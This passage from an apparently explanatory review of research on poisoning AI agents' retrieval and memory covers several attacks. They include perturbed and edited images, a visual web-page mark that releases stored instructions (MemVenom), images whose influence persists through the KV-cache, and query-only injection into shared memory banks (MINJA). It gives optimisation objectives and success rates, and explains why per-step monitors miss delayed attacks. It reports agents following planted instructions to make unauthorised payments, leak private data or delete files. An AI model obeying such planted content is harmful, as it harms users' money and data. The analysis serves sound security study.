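Retrieval was nearly the same across the models, so the differences in success come from how each model used the retrieved entry. GPT-4o-mini's 48.8% corresponds to 39 of 80 questions, while the other rates correspond to scores out of 16, so GPT-4o-mini probably had a broader test. GPT-4.1 and Gemini did worse on the oracle images than on the perturbed ones, and Bouzidi and colleagues conclude from this that perturbation can make an image more persuasive. The gaps are two and three questions. The oracle procedure also rewrote the questions to fit new captions, so the two conditions may not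 have used the same ones.

Planting more pictures didn't reliably help the attacker. With GPT-4o-mini, raising the number per category from one to five increased the attack's success rate on UniversalRAG from 39% to 59% but lowered it on the other three systems in that test.

#### What the success rates leave out

The results don't include a success rate for the clean condition. This matters because the planted answer in two of the four categories is "yes", so an assistant that approved every meal and exercise would score 50% without ever producing a planted name. The names are stronger evidence, because an assistant is unlikely to produce "Nelson Street" or "Paula Young" by chance, and at least five of NGMemory's 13 hits must be names.

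The reported success rate includes some answers that did not depend on the planted entry. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the planted answer to 56.3% of all questions, but to only 52.1% of those for which the system had retrieved the entry. If the model had given the planted answer only when the entry was retrieved, the second rate would be at least as high as the first. Bouzidi and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the model resists planted content.

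*The Illusion of Grounding* warns that a model may give the claimed answer because it tends to give that answer whatever the evidence. To rule this out here, an experimenter could reverse the conflict by perturbing a photo of fruit to pass for pasta with Parmesan, then see whether the assistant says no.

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 also raise doubts about how much the pixels contributed. In the existing-context case, UniversalRAG retrieved the altered images for 80.8% of questions, but the reported success rate was only 6.0%, so the perturbations seem to have rarely changed how the model interpreted the images. Yet it gave the planted answer to 9 of 16 new-topic questions. Some of these answers could be due to its tendency to say yes, and others to planted captions, which the appendix describes but the main text rules out.

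The appendix refers to four conditions but defines only three. It also mentions a "text_only" version of the conversations, which seems to pair the unaltered source picture with the target's caption. Its success rate could have settled the matter by showing how often the attack works without any perturbation, but the paper doesn't report it.

### False images without hidden noise

An attacker may not need hidden noise if a real picture of a fruit bowl works as well as a disguised one. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Vis-Poison*, using collections of images that a model consults to answer factual questions. They edit a genuine picture so that it visibly supports a wrong answer. In one example, the edited version of Rembrandt's self-portrait as Saint Paul shows him with a sword instead of a book.

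The attack changes details that a model is likely to leave out of a caption but may need to answer a question. A model captioning a photo of a rooster will mention the rooster but probably not its toes, so editing the toes leaves the caption accurate and the photo easy to find. When someone asks how many toes a rooster has, the model examines the feet in the photo and reports the wrong number.

To plan each edit, the open model Gemma 4-31B reads the question, the wrong answer and the original picture, then writes an editing instruction. The image editor FLUX.2 [klein] 9B carries out the instruction, and Gemma checks whether the result clearly supports the wrong answer. With one attempt per picture, 4,416 of 6,046 edits passed this check.

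Liang and colleagues selected 1,260 of these and added each to collections of up to 30,000 ordinary photos. One version of the system searched captions, and the other compared the question directly with image embeddings. Both passed only the top image to the answering model. An attack counted as successful if the system retrieved the edited picture and the model gave the wrong answer. With 30,000 photos, success ranged from 40.16% with Qwen3.6-Plus to 65.40% with Kimi-K2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are newer than any model in the Lucid tests, fell between about 41% and 63%.

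Differences in retrieval explain most of that range. The system found the edited picture for 57% to 88% of questions, depending on the captioning model, the encoder and the collection. Once it had the picture, each of the six models gave the wrong answer in 68% to 73% of cases. In Lucid's test of different models, by contrast, retrieval was nearly constant and the models' responses varied.

The study also measured dilution, which Qian described without giving figures. When GPT-5.4 wrote the captions, the system retrieved the edited picture for 89.1% of questions in a collection of 1,000 photos, 77.9% in one of 10,000 and 72.0% in one of 30,000. These photos were probably easy to outrank, because they showed everyday scenes and the questions were about particular birds, coins and buildings. An encyclopaedia or a personal photo library would contain genuine pictures of the same subjects.

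Colour edits produced the wrong answer in 86.9% of cases, object replacements in 83.0%, and layout edits in only 53.9%. For a shopping assistant, a false colour or a swapped product would therefore be a greater concern than a rearranged room.

Even on questions that the models had answered correctly without a picture, the edited image led them to the wrong answer in 62.4% of cases on average. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) found that models tend to rely on what they learned in training when the subject of a question appears in an image, and on the supplied information when the subject appears in text. Vis-Poison's results are compatible with this finding because its questions name their subject in words. Its prompt also tells the model to answer from the retrieved image, so a model that gives the wrong answer is following its instructions.

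The success rates count only edits that passed the check. If edits that failed the check count as failed attacks, the range falls to about 29% to 48% for an attacker who makes one attempt, though a real attacker could try again. In a sample of 180 cases where the edited picture ranked first, giving the model three images instead of one lowered the rate of wrong answers slightly, from 70.6% to 63.1%.

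Vis-Poison tested a reference collection rather than a personal memory bank, which affects the kind of image an attacker would choose. A user will notice if her own lunch photo now shows a fruit bowl, so an attacker who tampers with personal photos has reason to hide the change. She can't spot a change that way in a picture of a product or street she has never seen. For those pictures, a visible edit is easier to make, requires no surrogate encoder and would survive a filter that removes only hidden noise.

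## How a mark on a web page can release a stored poison

The agent retrieves the shopper's living-room photo because she asks for a desk. In MemVenom, the attack on web agents by Zhang and colleagues, something on the screen triggers retrieval of a stored entry, whatever the user has asked for.

At each step of a task, a web agent takes a screenshot of the current page, searches its memory bank for similar items, and chooses its next action, such as clicking or typing. In the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, the search query is the screenshot alone, without the user's words. A ten-step task therefore involves ten searches, any of which can retrieve a planted entry.

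Suppose the shopper sends such an agent to find a desk, and it opens a page where a dishonest seller has placed a small visual mark. The mark makes the agent's screenshot resemble an entry that the attacker has planted in the memory bank. The agent retrieves that entry, which contains an instruction to transfer money before continuing the search. In one of the tests, the user wanted a highly rated Cadillac dealer, and the planted entry contained an instruction to make a transfer at a mock bank.

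Earlier attacks also used marks on the screen as triggers, but usually for a fault trained into the model. *VisualTrap* (2025) describes an attacker who corrupts a model's training so that it clicks in the wrong place when a mark appears, then releases the model. MemVenom corrupts only the memory and leaves the model unchanged. It also differs from Lucid, which Bouzidi and colleagues call "trigger-free" because it needs no mark when the user asks a question.

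### Three linked entries

The attack divides its work among three kinds of entry in a graph memory, where links connect related items:

- The recall item is an image that closely matches any page carrying the mark.
- The goal item contains the attacker's instruction, such as making a payment.
- The priority item is there to make the agent put what it remembers before what the user asked for.

Only the recall item has to rank high in the search. The memory system follows that item's links and returns the goal and priority items as related context. An attacker can change the aim by replacing only the goal item. In a flat list without links, the goal and priority items would each have to rank high on their own, or the attacker would have to fit everything into one entry. Zhang and colleagues tested only the graph version.

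The priority item combines a perturbation with text inside the image. The text is faint enough for a person to overlook, but a vision-language model can read it. The perturbation pushes the model's interpretation of the image in the same direction as the text.

### Making marked pages resemble one another

A furniture shop, a weather report and a flight-status page look nothing alike, so their embeddings are normally far apart. The attacker needs a mark that brings them together wherever it appears. The idea comes from text. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, looked for a short phrase that would move every request containing it into a region of its own. Leaving out two side conditions, on the agent's output and on how natural the phrase sounds, they minimise

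$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert\;-\;\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_j-c_i\rVert$$

Here $z_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th of $n$ sample requests with the trigger added, $\bar z$ is the average of these embeddings, and $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the centres of the clusters that ordinary stored items form. The first sum is small when triggered requests lie close together. The second sum is large when they lie far from these centres, and because of the minus sign, greater distance lowers the total. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two sums.

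MemVenom has the same two aims but uses screenshots instead of requests and a visual mark instead of the phrase. After optimising the mark, Zhang and colleagues add it to a set of sample pages, find the page nearest the centre of the cluster these marked pages form, and store it as the recall item. A new page with the mark should land in the same cluster and have the recall item as one of its closest neighbours.

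Retrieval is easier here than in Visual Inception because the attacker shapes both the stored item and the query. The mark also avoids a problem with AgentPoison, whose trigger must appear in the user's request. Few users would type an attacker's odd phrase, but many web pages carry content from strangers, so an attacker could place the mark there.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the planted entries stay dormant without the mark, and found that the agent rarely retrieved them. When the mark was present, recall stayed high as they varied the number of items fetched, which suggests that the recall item ranks near the top. Marks optimised on one image encoder also worked on others, though less well.

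### From recall to a payment

Three rates describe the outcome. Let $R$ be the event that the agent retrieves at least one planted item, and $A$ the event that it carries out the attacker's goal. Then

$$P(R \cap A) = P(R)\times P(A \mid R)$$

The end-to-end success rate is the recall rate (how often the agent retrieves the poison) multiplied by the action rate (how often it acts once it has retrieved the poison). When Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct ran SeeAct and the attack's goal was to make the agent open a decoy page, the recall rate was 98.04% and the action rate was 46.59%, giving an end-to-end rate of 45.68%.

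The tests covered four models and three agents: SeeAct, LiteWebAgent and a web agent built on the ReAct pattern. The four goals were opening a decoy page, making an unauthorised payment, submitting private data and deleting a file. All the harmful actions took place on mock pages, whose server recorded whether the agent had made the expected transfer or deletion. This is a more reliable measure than the text similarity used in Qian's shop.

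The payment is the goal closest to shopping. The end-to-end rates for it were:

| Model | SeeAct | LiteWebAgent | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 96.75% | 49.82% | 49.65% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.35% | 47.09% | 50.41% |
| Qwen3-VL-PLUS | 91.09% | 58.82% | 83.57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.62% | 75.17% | 34.75% |

Recall explains almost none of this variation, because it was at least 94% in all twelve cases. For GPT-5.4, recall was between 97% and 99%, while the action rate was 29.41% in SeeAct, 35.29% in the ReAct agent and 76.47% in LiteWebAgent. With the same poison, the model was more than twice as likely to pay in LiteWebAgent as in either of the other agents. The surrounding software, including its instructions to the model and how it presents recalled material, evidently matters a great deal.

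GPT-5.4 was also much less likely to make the payment than to delete the file. In SeeAct, it deleted the file in 90.91% of cases after recalling the poison. It may have had more training against unauthorised payments, but the payee's account name, which contained the words "attacker" and "demo", may also have affected the result. A model might refuse to pay an account with "attacker" in its name, or pay because "demo" suggests that no real money is involved. A plausible seller's name would have made a better test.

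The paper's best-known figure, 99.15% for GPT-5.4, comes from the decoy-page goal in the ReAct agent, where the agent only has to visit an address. For payments, the same model and agent reached 34.75%, which is more relevant to anyone considering letting an agent make payments.

### What each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the attack in turn, using the decoy-page goal with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in SeeAct:

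| Version | Recall rate | Action rate | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 96.23% | 97.65% | 93.97% |
| Without the recall item | 0% | 94.12% | 0% |
| Without the priority item | 98.31% | 76.47% | 75.18% |

Without the recall item, the agent never found the poison. That row's action rate of 94.12% is puzzling, because the rate is defined only for cases in which the agent retrieved something. Perhaps the researchers gave the agent the goal and priority items directly to see what it would do with them.

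Without the priority item, the attack still succeeded 76.47% of the time, so a plain instruction recalled from memory was usually enough for this model. That rate is the same as the action rate of the text-only version discussed earlier, so the whole gain from the priority item seems to come from its image.

MemVenom's advantage over attacks designed for text shrinks when the agent uses a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison to the same agents and the same decoy-page goal. With Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in SeeAct, its end-to-end success rate was 74.28%, about 20 points below MemVenom's. With Qwen3-VL-PLUS, the gap was 4 points in SeeAct (85.10% against 89.34%) and 2 points in the ReAct agent (86.91% against 89.26%). Two other adapted attacks, CPA and BadChain, did much worse, mostly because the agent often failed to retrieve their entries. The agent also retrieved CPA's entries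 on pages without the mark.

### Seventeen tasks

The percentages are less precise than they look. GPT-5.4's three action rates for payments equal 5, 13 and 6 out of 17, and the other action rates in the payment tests fit either 17 or 88 tasks. With 17 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 53% for SeeAct's 5 successes and 53% to 90% for LiteWebAgent's 13. The two agents probably differ, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The ablation is similarly imprecise. An action rate of 76.47% is 13 out of 17 tasks, so the priority item accounts for between three and four tasks.

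The recall rates don't match a count of 17 tasks. GPT-5.4's 97.30% in SeeAct, for example, would be about 16.5 successes. Recall probably counts individual searches, of which each task has several, while the action rate counts tasks. If so, the reported end-to-end rate, which is the product of the two, isn't the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded. This hardly matters when recall is close to 100%, but in one case, GPT-5.4 in the ReAct agent with the private-data goal, recall was only 53.57%. The reported end-to-end rate there is 22.52%. If the poison came up at least once in every task, the attack may have succeeded in about 42% of them.

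Normal-task success was also measured on only 17 tasks, and it was low. Before any poisoning, SeeAct completed two or three tasks (11.76% to 17.65%), LiteWebAgent four to six, and the ReAct agent five to eight. Each unpoisoned agent was measured once for each attack goal, so these ranges show that results can differ by three tasks by chance. After poisoning, LiteWebAgent went from four completed tasks to seven in one comparison. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack mostly preserves normal performance. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but a test this small could miss a considerable loss.

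The low success rates also raise doubt about whether these agents resemble ones that people would use. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, introduced SeeAct and the tasks that Zhang and colleagues drew on. Their version of SeeAct, running the much older GPT-4V, completed 37.8% of 90 tasks on live websites. Human annotators judged those results, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a model, Qwen3-VL-PLUS, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4, using only screenshots, scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, another browsing test. That is the developer's own figure on different tasks, but it is far above two out of 17.

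A struggling agent may be more likely to follow any clear instruction. In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this using a text-only attack on web agents' memories. They made the browser unreliable by dropping clicks, reversing scrolls and garbling typed text. The share of tasks in which GPT-5-mini obeyed a planted instruction aimed at struggling agents rose from 3.6% to 32.5%, and for GPT-5.2 it rose from 6.4% to 23.4%. The disrupted agents were also allowed 37 steps instead of 15, which gave them more chances to go wrong. If difficulty makes agents more obedient, MemVenom's rates could overstate the risk for a competent agent. The payment results give only mixed support, since SeeAct was the worst at normal tasks and the most easily exploited with all three Qwen models, but the least easily exploited with GPT-5.4.

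### Getting the mark onto the page

The user tasks ran on public websites that the researchers didn't control, so they presumably added the mark in their own browser or to the screenshots. A real attacker would have to get the mark onto the page in an advertisement, a product picture or some other upload. The mark would then have to survive resizing, compression and layout changes. *AgentRAE* (2026) argues that an outsider cannot inject pixels into the screenshots that a phone's operating system produces, so its attack uses app notifications as the visual trigger.

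A mark's position can matter as much as its pattern. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed optimised image patches on real web pages to make computer-use agents run harmful commands, with no memory involved. A patch produced the intended command text in 11 of 12 trials at the position used in training, but in none of the 96 trials across eight shifted positions. However, *MIP against Agent* (2025) reports that similar patches generalise across screen configurations, so sensitivity to position may depend on how an attacker trains the patches.

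MemVenom's mark only has to bring the recall item into the top k, which is easier than making the model write an exact command, as a patch must. The mark may therefore still work when moved farther than a patch could be, but Zhang and colleagues report no test in which they moved it.

Liu and colleagues also show that an attack can often make a model write the target text without making the intended change to the computer. Across 600 cases with five open models, the patches produced the target text in 84.5% of cases and the intended change in 20.3%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the target text every time but never completed the harmful action. MemVenom's server-side checks count only completed actions, so they don't overstate an attack's success in this way.

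### Getting the entries into memory

The largest assumption is still that the attacker has access to the memory, since Zhang and colleagues insert all three entries into the graph themselves. Zou and colleagues describe an attack that doesn't need direct access. Some agents save a raw record of the pages they visit, so a seller can hide instructions in a product page, and an agent that views the page while shopping will store them. Days later, when the user gives the agent a related task on another website, the agent retrieves the old record.

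But Zou and colleagues' success rates don't cover that whole route. To compare models fairly, they constructed the browsing records that contained the instructions and paired each with a later task on a similar subject. The 23.4% for GPT-5.2 is therefore more comparable to MemVenom's action rate than to its end-to-end rate.

Nobody appears to have combined the two attacks, though part of MemVenom would suit this route well. Its recall item is a screenshot of a marked page, so an agent that saves screenshots could create one by visiting such a page. The text on the page could supply the goal. The priority item would be harder to deliver, because the agent's software controls which entries are linked, but the ablation suggests that an attacker could omit it for some models.

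## How long an image keeps its influence

The shopper uploads her living-room photo one month and asks about a desk the next. How long the photo can affect the agent depends on where it, or some trace of it, is kept. During the conversation, the photo stays in the context window, and the model can use it for every answer. The model also keeps the results of calculations it made while the photo was visible, and these may outlast the photo. After the conversation ends, the agent can recover the photo only from its memory bank. Researchers have measured persistence mostly within single conversations, although the memory bank could let an image influence the agent for months.

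### While the image is in the conversation

In Visual Memory Injection, the attack by Schlarmann and Hein, a user shares an altered picture in her first message and then talks about other things. The attacker wants the model to behave normally until a chosen topic comes up, but can't know when that will be. The attack therefore looks for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \log p(y_a \mid t_a, \tilde{x}) + \log p(y_\star \mid c^{(k)} \oplus t_\star, \tilde{x})$$

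within a perturbation budget of 8/255. Here $t_a$ is an opening question, such as "Where is this place?", and $y_a$ is its correct answer. The trigger question $t_\star$ might be "Which stock should I buy?", and $y_\star$ is the attacker's answer. The symbol $c^{(k)}$ stands for the conversation before turn $k$, and $\oplus$ joins pieces of text.

The first term keeps the opening reply correct, which Schlarmann and Hein call benign anchoring. The second makes the attacker's answer likely when the trigger question arrives. The optimisation changes the conversation's length every five steps, moving the trigger question from turn 2 to turn 8 and then starting again. This context-cycling prepares the image for a trigger question at any time.

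On Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an older method that optimised only for the attacker's answer failed almost completely after the first turn, partly because the stock advice also appeared in unrelated replies. Anchoring made this less common, but the attack still worked only in very short conversations. Adding a fixed eight-turn conversation to the optimisation helped considerably, and varying that conversation's length gave the best results.

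The tests ran for up to 27 turns: the opening question, up to 25 unrelated requests and the trigger question. Schlarmann and Hein tried to make the three open-weight models recommend GameStop shares, a Motorola phone, a political party or the "Apple iCar", which doesn't exist. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the target in its final answer and in none of its replies to the unrelated requests.

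Every model gave the attacker's answer for at least some images in every scenario. Some of the printed conversations show models recommending GameStop and the Motorola phone after 25 unrelated exchanges. In the longest conversations, more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) separate the image from the trigger question. Schlarmann and Hein plot success rates by turn but don't tabulate them, and describe them as substantial. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL. Even a moderate rate would be useful to an attacker, who can test many pictures and post only those that work.

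The model doesn't always behave normally in the meantime. Qwen2.5-VL began its answer to a question about organising an email inbox by stating that the user couldn't do it with "this picture". In another conversation, Qwen3-VL recommended an Apple iMac to a user who wanted a car, then added that the iMac was a computer. A user might notice such replies but would have little reason to suspect that a holiday photo caused them.

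### After the image has gone

Deleting the image from the conversation works against the original attack. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) blocked the model's access to the image just before the trigger question, and the success rate fell to 0%. They then asked whether an attacker could design an image that would still influence the model after being removed.

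The answer depends on how a language model reads. At each layer of the network, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. When it processes a later token $t$, it combines the values of the tokens it can see:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

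The weight $\alpha_{ts}$ is large when the later token's query $q_t$ matches the key of token $s$, and $d$ is the length of each key. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This cache is separate from the memory bank.

Removing an image takes its tokens out of the attention sum, but the keys and values of the text that followed stay the same. The model computed them with the image in context, so they can carry information about the image into later answers.

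Dobre and colleagues exploited this by computing the second term of the attack with the image already hidden. The optimisation could then succeed only by changing the cached numbers of the surrounding text. They tested the resulting images on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, with these results for the stock and party recommendations:

| When the model loses the image | What it can still see | Success |
|---|---|---|
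| Just before the trigger question | All the text | About 80–90% |
| After the opening reply | All the text | About 80–90% |
| Once it has written a summary | The system prompt, the summary and later turns | 89% |
| After the opening reply, before a later summary | The system prompt, the summary and later turns | 70% |

The last two rows imitate compaction, in which a system replaces a long conversation with a summary to save space. In these tests, the system also keeps the summary's cached keys and values. When the image stayed visible until the model had written the summary, the attack's success rate was 96% immediately afterwards and 78% after four more turns. Dobre and colleagues counted a trial as a failure if the summary named the target, GameStop, so the attack couldn't succeed by putting the name in the summary.

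These figures favour the attacker. For the compaction tests, Dobre and colleagues optimised three versions of each image and reported the best one at each conversation length. Using a single version for all lengths changed the averages only slightly, to 85% and 68%. But when they also required coherent summaries and recommendations and no unusable replies during the conversation, success fell to 64.4% and 56.8%. Without compaction, attacks on the car and phone recommendations succeeded only about 40% to 60% of the time. Those tests used everyday photos instead of photos of landmarks, so either the pictures or the products could explain the difference.

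Longer conversations weaken the effect, but an attacker can reduce this by optimising the image on longer conversations. For the stock recommendation, images optimised on conversations with up to six unrelated turns still worked for 50% of landmarks after 100 turns. Optimising on up to 12 turns raised this to 85%. Both figures again take the best of three versions; the averages over all versions were 23% and 42%. On a second model, Gemma-4-12B, success was above 90% for up to three unrelated turns and 73% after six.

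#### What clears the cache

To check that the cache carried the effect, Dobre and colleagues kept the text of a successful attack but rebuilt the cache from the unaltered image. The model never gave the attacker's answer. When they instead combined text from a normal conversation with a cache built from the altered image, the attack still worked in 57% or 92% of cases, depending on when the image had been optimised to disappear, even though the conversation contained nothing for an inspector to remove.

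Recomputing the cache without the altered image stops the attack but takes extra time and memory. Many ordinary systems do this anyway, because they reuse a cache only when the beginning of the prompt is identical, and deleting an image changes the prompt. The danger is greater in systems that discard image tokens or old text but keep the numbers computed from them. Dobre and colleagues did not test a system that passes only a text summary to a fresh session. Such a system would not carry over the cached numbers, although a summary that named the attacker's product could still influence the answer.

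A single direction in the model's internal activity also separated successful attacks from failed ones quite well. Operators can't yet use this to detect attacks, because the calculation compares the altered image with the original, which they wouldn't have.

The attack requires the model's weights, and Dobre and colleagues didn't test it on models whose weights the attacker lacks. With this attack, a photo could influence a conversation a month later only if the system kept the cache that long. An agent that retrieves the living-room photo from its memory bank instead processes the altered pixels again.

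### Does a hijacked answer strengthen the attack?

Qian describes how a poisoned image in a memory bank can become more influential over time. In persistence, the last of the attack's four stages, the agent saves its manipulated recommendations to memory, where they reinforce later ones. For example, the agent might recommend a Brand X desk, save that recommendation, and retrieve it when the shopper asks for shelves.

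This is plausible for an agent that stores its own replies. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks on agents' memories, describes the process with two equations:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Before session $t$, the agent uses the request $x_t$ to retrieve material $c_t$ from the existing memory $M_{t-1}$. After the session, it updates the memory using the session record $\tau_t$. If the retrieved material changed the session, that change can enter the updated memory.

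Qian proposed that a manipulated recommendation could enter the memory bank and change a later one, but the paper reports no test of this. The experiment with two poisoned images doesn't test it either, because the attacker planted both.

The shopper's reaction could also reverse the effect, since the agent may record that she dislikes Brand X if she rejects the desk. If she buys it, the agent may correctly record that she owns a Brand X desk, and could later reasonably recommend matching shelves. An operator who found the poisoned photo would then have no false statement to delete. Qian's users were scripted, so their reactions don't show how often either outcome would occur.

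#### The figure of 4.2 turns

Qian reports a "hijack depth" of 4.2 but defines it only as a number of conversation turns. It could be the number of turns the photo influenced, which would measure persistence, or the number that passed before the manipulation appeared.

The average depth of 0.8 for the agent protected by Qian's defence makes the measure harder to interpret. If the average covers only successful attacks, a typical success lasted less than one turn, which makes little sense for an attack that changed a recommendation. If failed attacks count as zero, dividing the average depth by the memory-attributed success rate gives 5.1 turns per success without the defence and 9.6 with it, so the few attacks that got past the defence would have lasted almost twice as long.

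Under either reading, the 4.2 figure counts turns within a conversation, so it doesn't show that the photo was still effective after a week or that one bad recommendation caused another.

### Deletion, summaries and newer items

Deleting a poisoned photo from the memory bank stops the agent from retrieving the photo, but the agent can still retrieve recommendations that the photo influenced and that it saved earlier. Suppose the photo changes 75% of furniture recommendations and the agent saves half of the changed ones in a form that names Brand X. If requests are independent, the chance that the bank contains at least one of these entries is 37.5% after one request and about 76% after three. To remove them, an operator would have to trace them to the photo, which is possible only if the agent recorded which memories it used for each answer.

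Summarising an image can end its influence or preserve it. If the system discards the original image and keeps only a written summary, the perturbation is lost, but the summary may still contain a false description of the photo, as Mem0's stored facts can. *MemPoison* (2026) studies text attacks on memory systems that extract and rewrite what they store. It notes that this processing can remove or alter an attacker's text, but that language models tend to copy names unchanged, so the attack makes its trigger resemble a name. A brand is already a name, so "Brand X" could remain after several rounds of summarising even as the details around it disappear.

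Newer items can push the poisoned photo out of the top k if they match the same requests. The living-room photo in the earlier example had a similarity of 0.31 to the request for office furniture. Suppose the similarities of newer furniture photos follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.03. About 2.3% of them would score above 0.31, so the shopper would need to add roughly 220 before five could be expected to outrank the poisoned photo. If the poisoned photo's similarity were 0.28, about 32 would be enough. A busy shop's pooled memory might receive 220 furniture photos in a day, but one shopper might never upload that many.

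A developer could make a poisoned image lose influence faster by lowering the scores of older items. That would also weaken useful old memories, such as a photo of a room that hasn't changed. And if the system measures age from the last time it retrieved an item, every successful attack would make the poisoned photo count as new again.

Qian reports no success rates by the age of the poisoned image, so the paper doesn't show how quickly any of this happens. Evidence that planted memories can last comes from text. *Hidden in Memory*, a 2026 study, describes false memories about a user that an assistant saves after reading a manipulated document or web page, and that can go unused before reappearing in several later conversations. The same could happen with a saved picture, but unlike a sentence, a picture depends on an encoder interpreting its perturbation in the attacker's favour.

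### Why checking one step at a time can fail

Delay also makes an attack harder to notice. The shopper's photo looks like a living room when she uploads it. When the agent later retrieves it, a picture of furniture seems relevant to a request for a desk. The agent then recommends a real desk that the shop sells. A reviewer who examined each step alone could approve all of them, because the problem is the connection between the photo and the brand.

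*AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire, describes experiments that its author, a University of Calgary researcher, ran with Hadis Karimipour. They examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, or records of an agent's successive steps. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks in particular could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared.

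Backdoors and slow drift escape detection for different reasons. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, so earlier checks find no harmful behaviour. Slow drift changes behaviour from the start, but each step is too small to be caught. If an alarm sounds when an agent's preference for a brand rises by 10 percentage points between sessions, an attack that adds 2 points each session will never set it off, even though the total after 20 sessions is 40 points. Comparing the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour 20 sessions earlier would reveal the change.

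The article is a summary for general readers, so it is weaker evidence than a paper with full methods and results. The 2,614 figure is the number of trajectories examined, not the number of attacks that escaped detection. The article's example of a poisoned memory is a sentence in a notebook, so the findings don't show how often a delayed image attack would pass the same checks.

Analysing an agent's complete trajectory helps detect prompt injection, but delayed attacks remain difficult to catch. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector that takes this approach. In a test on 1,722 trajectories, it missed 12 attacks and raised 14 false alarms. Eight of the missed attacks were delayed, with one or two corrupted steps surrounded by normal behaviour. A poisoned photo could be even harder to catch, because the upload and the recommendation may belong to different sessions, and a detector that analyses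 one session at a time would never analyse them together.

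## How poison in a shared memory reaches other users

An attacker would gain far more if one upload could steer thousands of shoppers. Qian names cross-user and platform-wide attacks but tested neither. No other published study appears to have measured how an image that one user adds to a shared memory changes the answers other users get.

The closest evidence comes from text-based attacks, such as DrunkAgent's edited product descriptions, and from a simulation in which agents pass images to one another.

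### Poisoning a bank by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack on agents that keep one memory bank for all their users. These agents store each question with the reasoning that answered it, and retrieve similar records as examples when a new question arrives. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the replies.

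Suppose an attacker wants requests for one desk to lead to another. He asks an ordinary question about the first desk and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look up the second one instead. The agent repeats the explanation at the start of its reasoning, and the system stores the question and reasoning as a record. The attacker then asks again with a slightly shorter explanation. The agent now has its earlier record as an example, so it makes the same switch with less prompting. After the attacker has shortened the explanation four or five times, the stored question looks entirely ordinary, but the stored reasoning still replaces the first desk with the second. When another user asks about the first desk, the search finds this very similar question and the agent copies its reasoning.

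Dong and colleagues tried this on three kinds of agent:

| Task | What the attacker swaps | Model | Records planted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | One patient for another | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records (eICU) | One drug for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Web shop | One product for another | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Web shop | One product for another | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
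| Multiple-choice questions | The right answer for a wrong one | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% for each |

On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended record, and 76.8% of the victims' later questions triggered the planted reasoning. Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained that reasoning, so the web shop figures don't measure purchases.

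The web shop stores a record only if the user is satisfied with the result. That rule keeps out honest mistakes, but it does little against MINJA because the user who judges the result is the attacker.

The tests also favoured the attacker because other users added almost nothing about the victim's term to the memory bank. For each pair of terms in the hospital and shop tests, the attacker sent several versions of 15 questions. Other users contributed 50 questions, none of which mentioned the victim's term. The hospital agent stores everything, so five versions of each question would leave 75 of the attacker's records in the bank, more than all other users had added.

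### When the bank already holds good answers

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a hospital agent whose memory bank already held six correct records, four of them general health questions and two about the victim.

| Earlier records | Attacker's questions | Records fetched | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
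|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Six good records stopped most attacks when the agent fetched only three records. At that setting, doubling the attacker's questions from two to four made no real difference. Fetching more records helped the attacker because it brought in poisoned ones that had ranked too low before. In the last row, the bank holds six earlier records and four from the attacker, so a search for ten would return all of them. Even then, GPT-4o-mini followed the poisoned records less often than when the bank had started empty, presumably because the search also returned correct examples.

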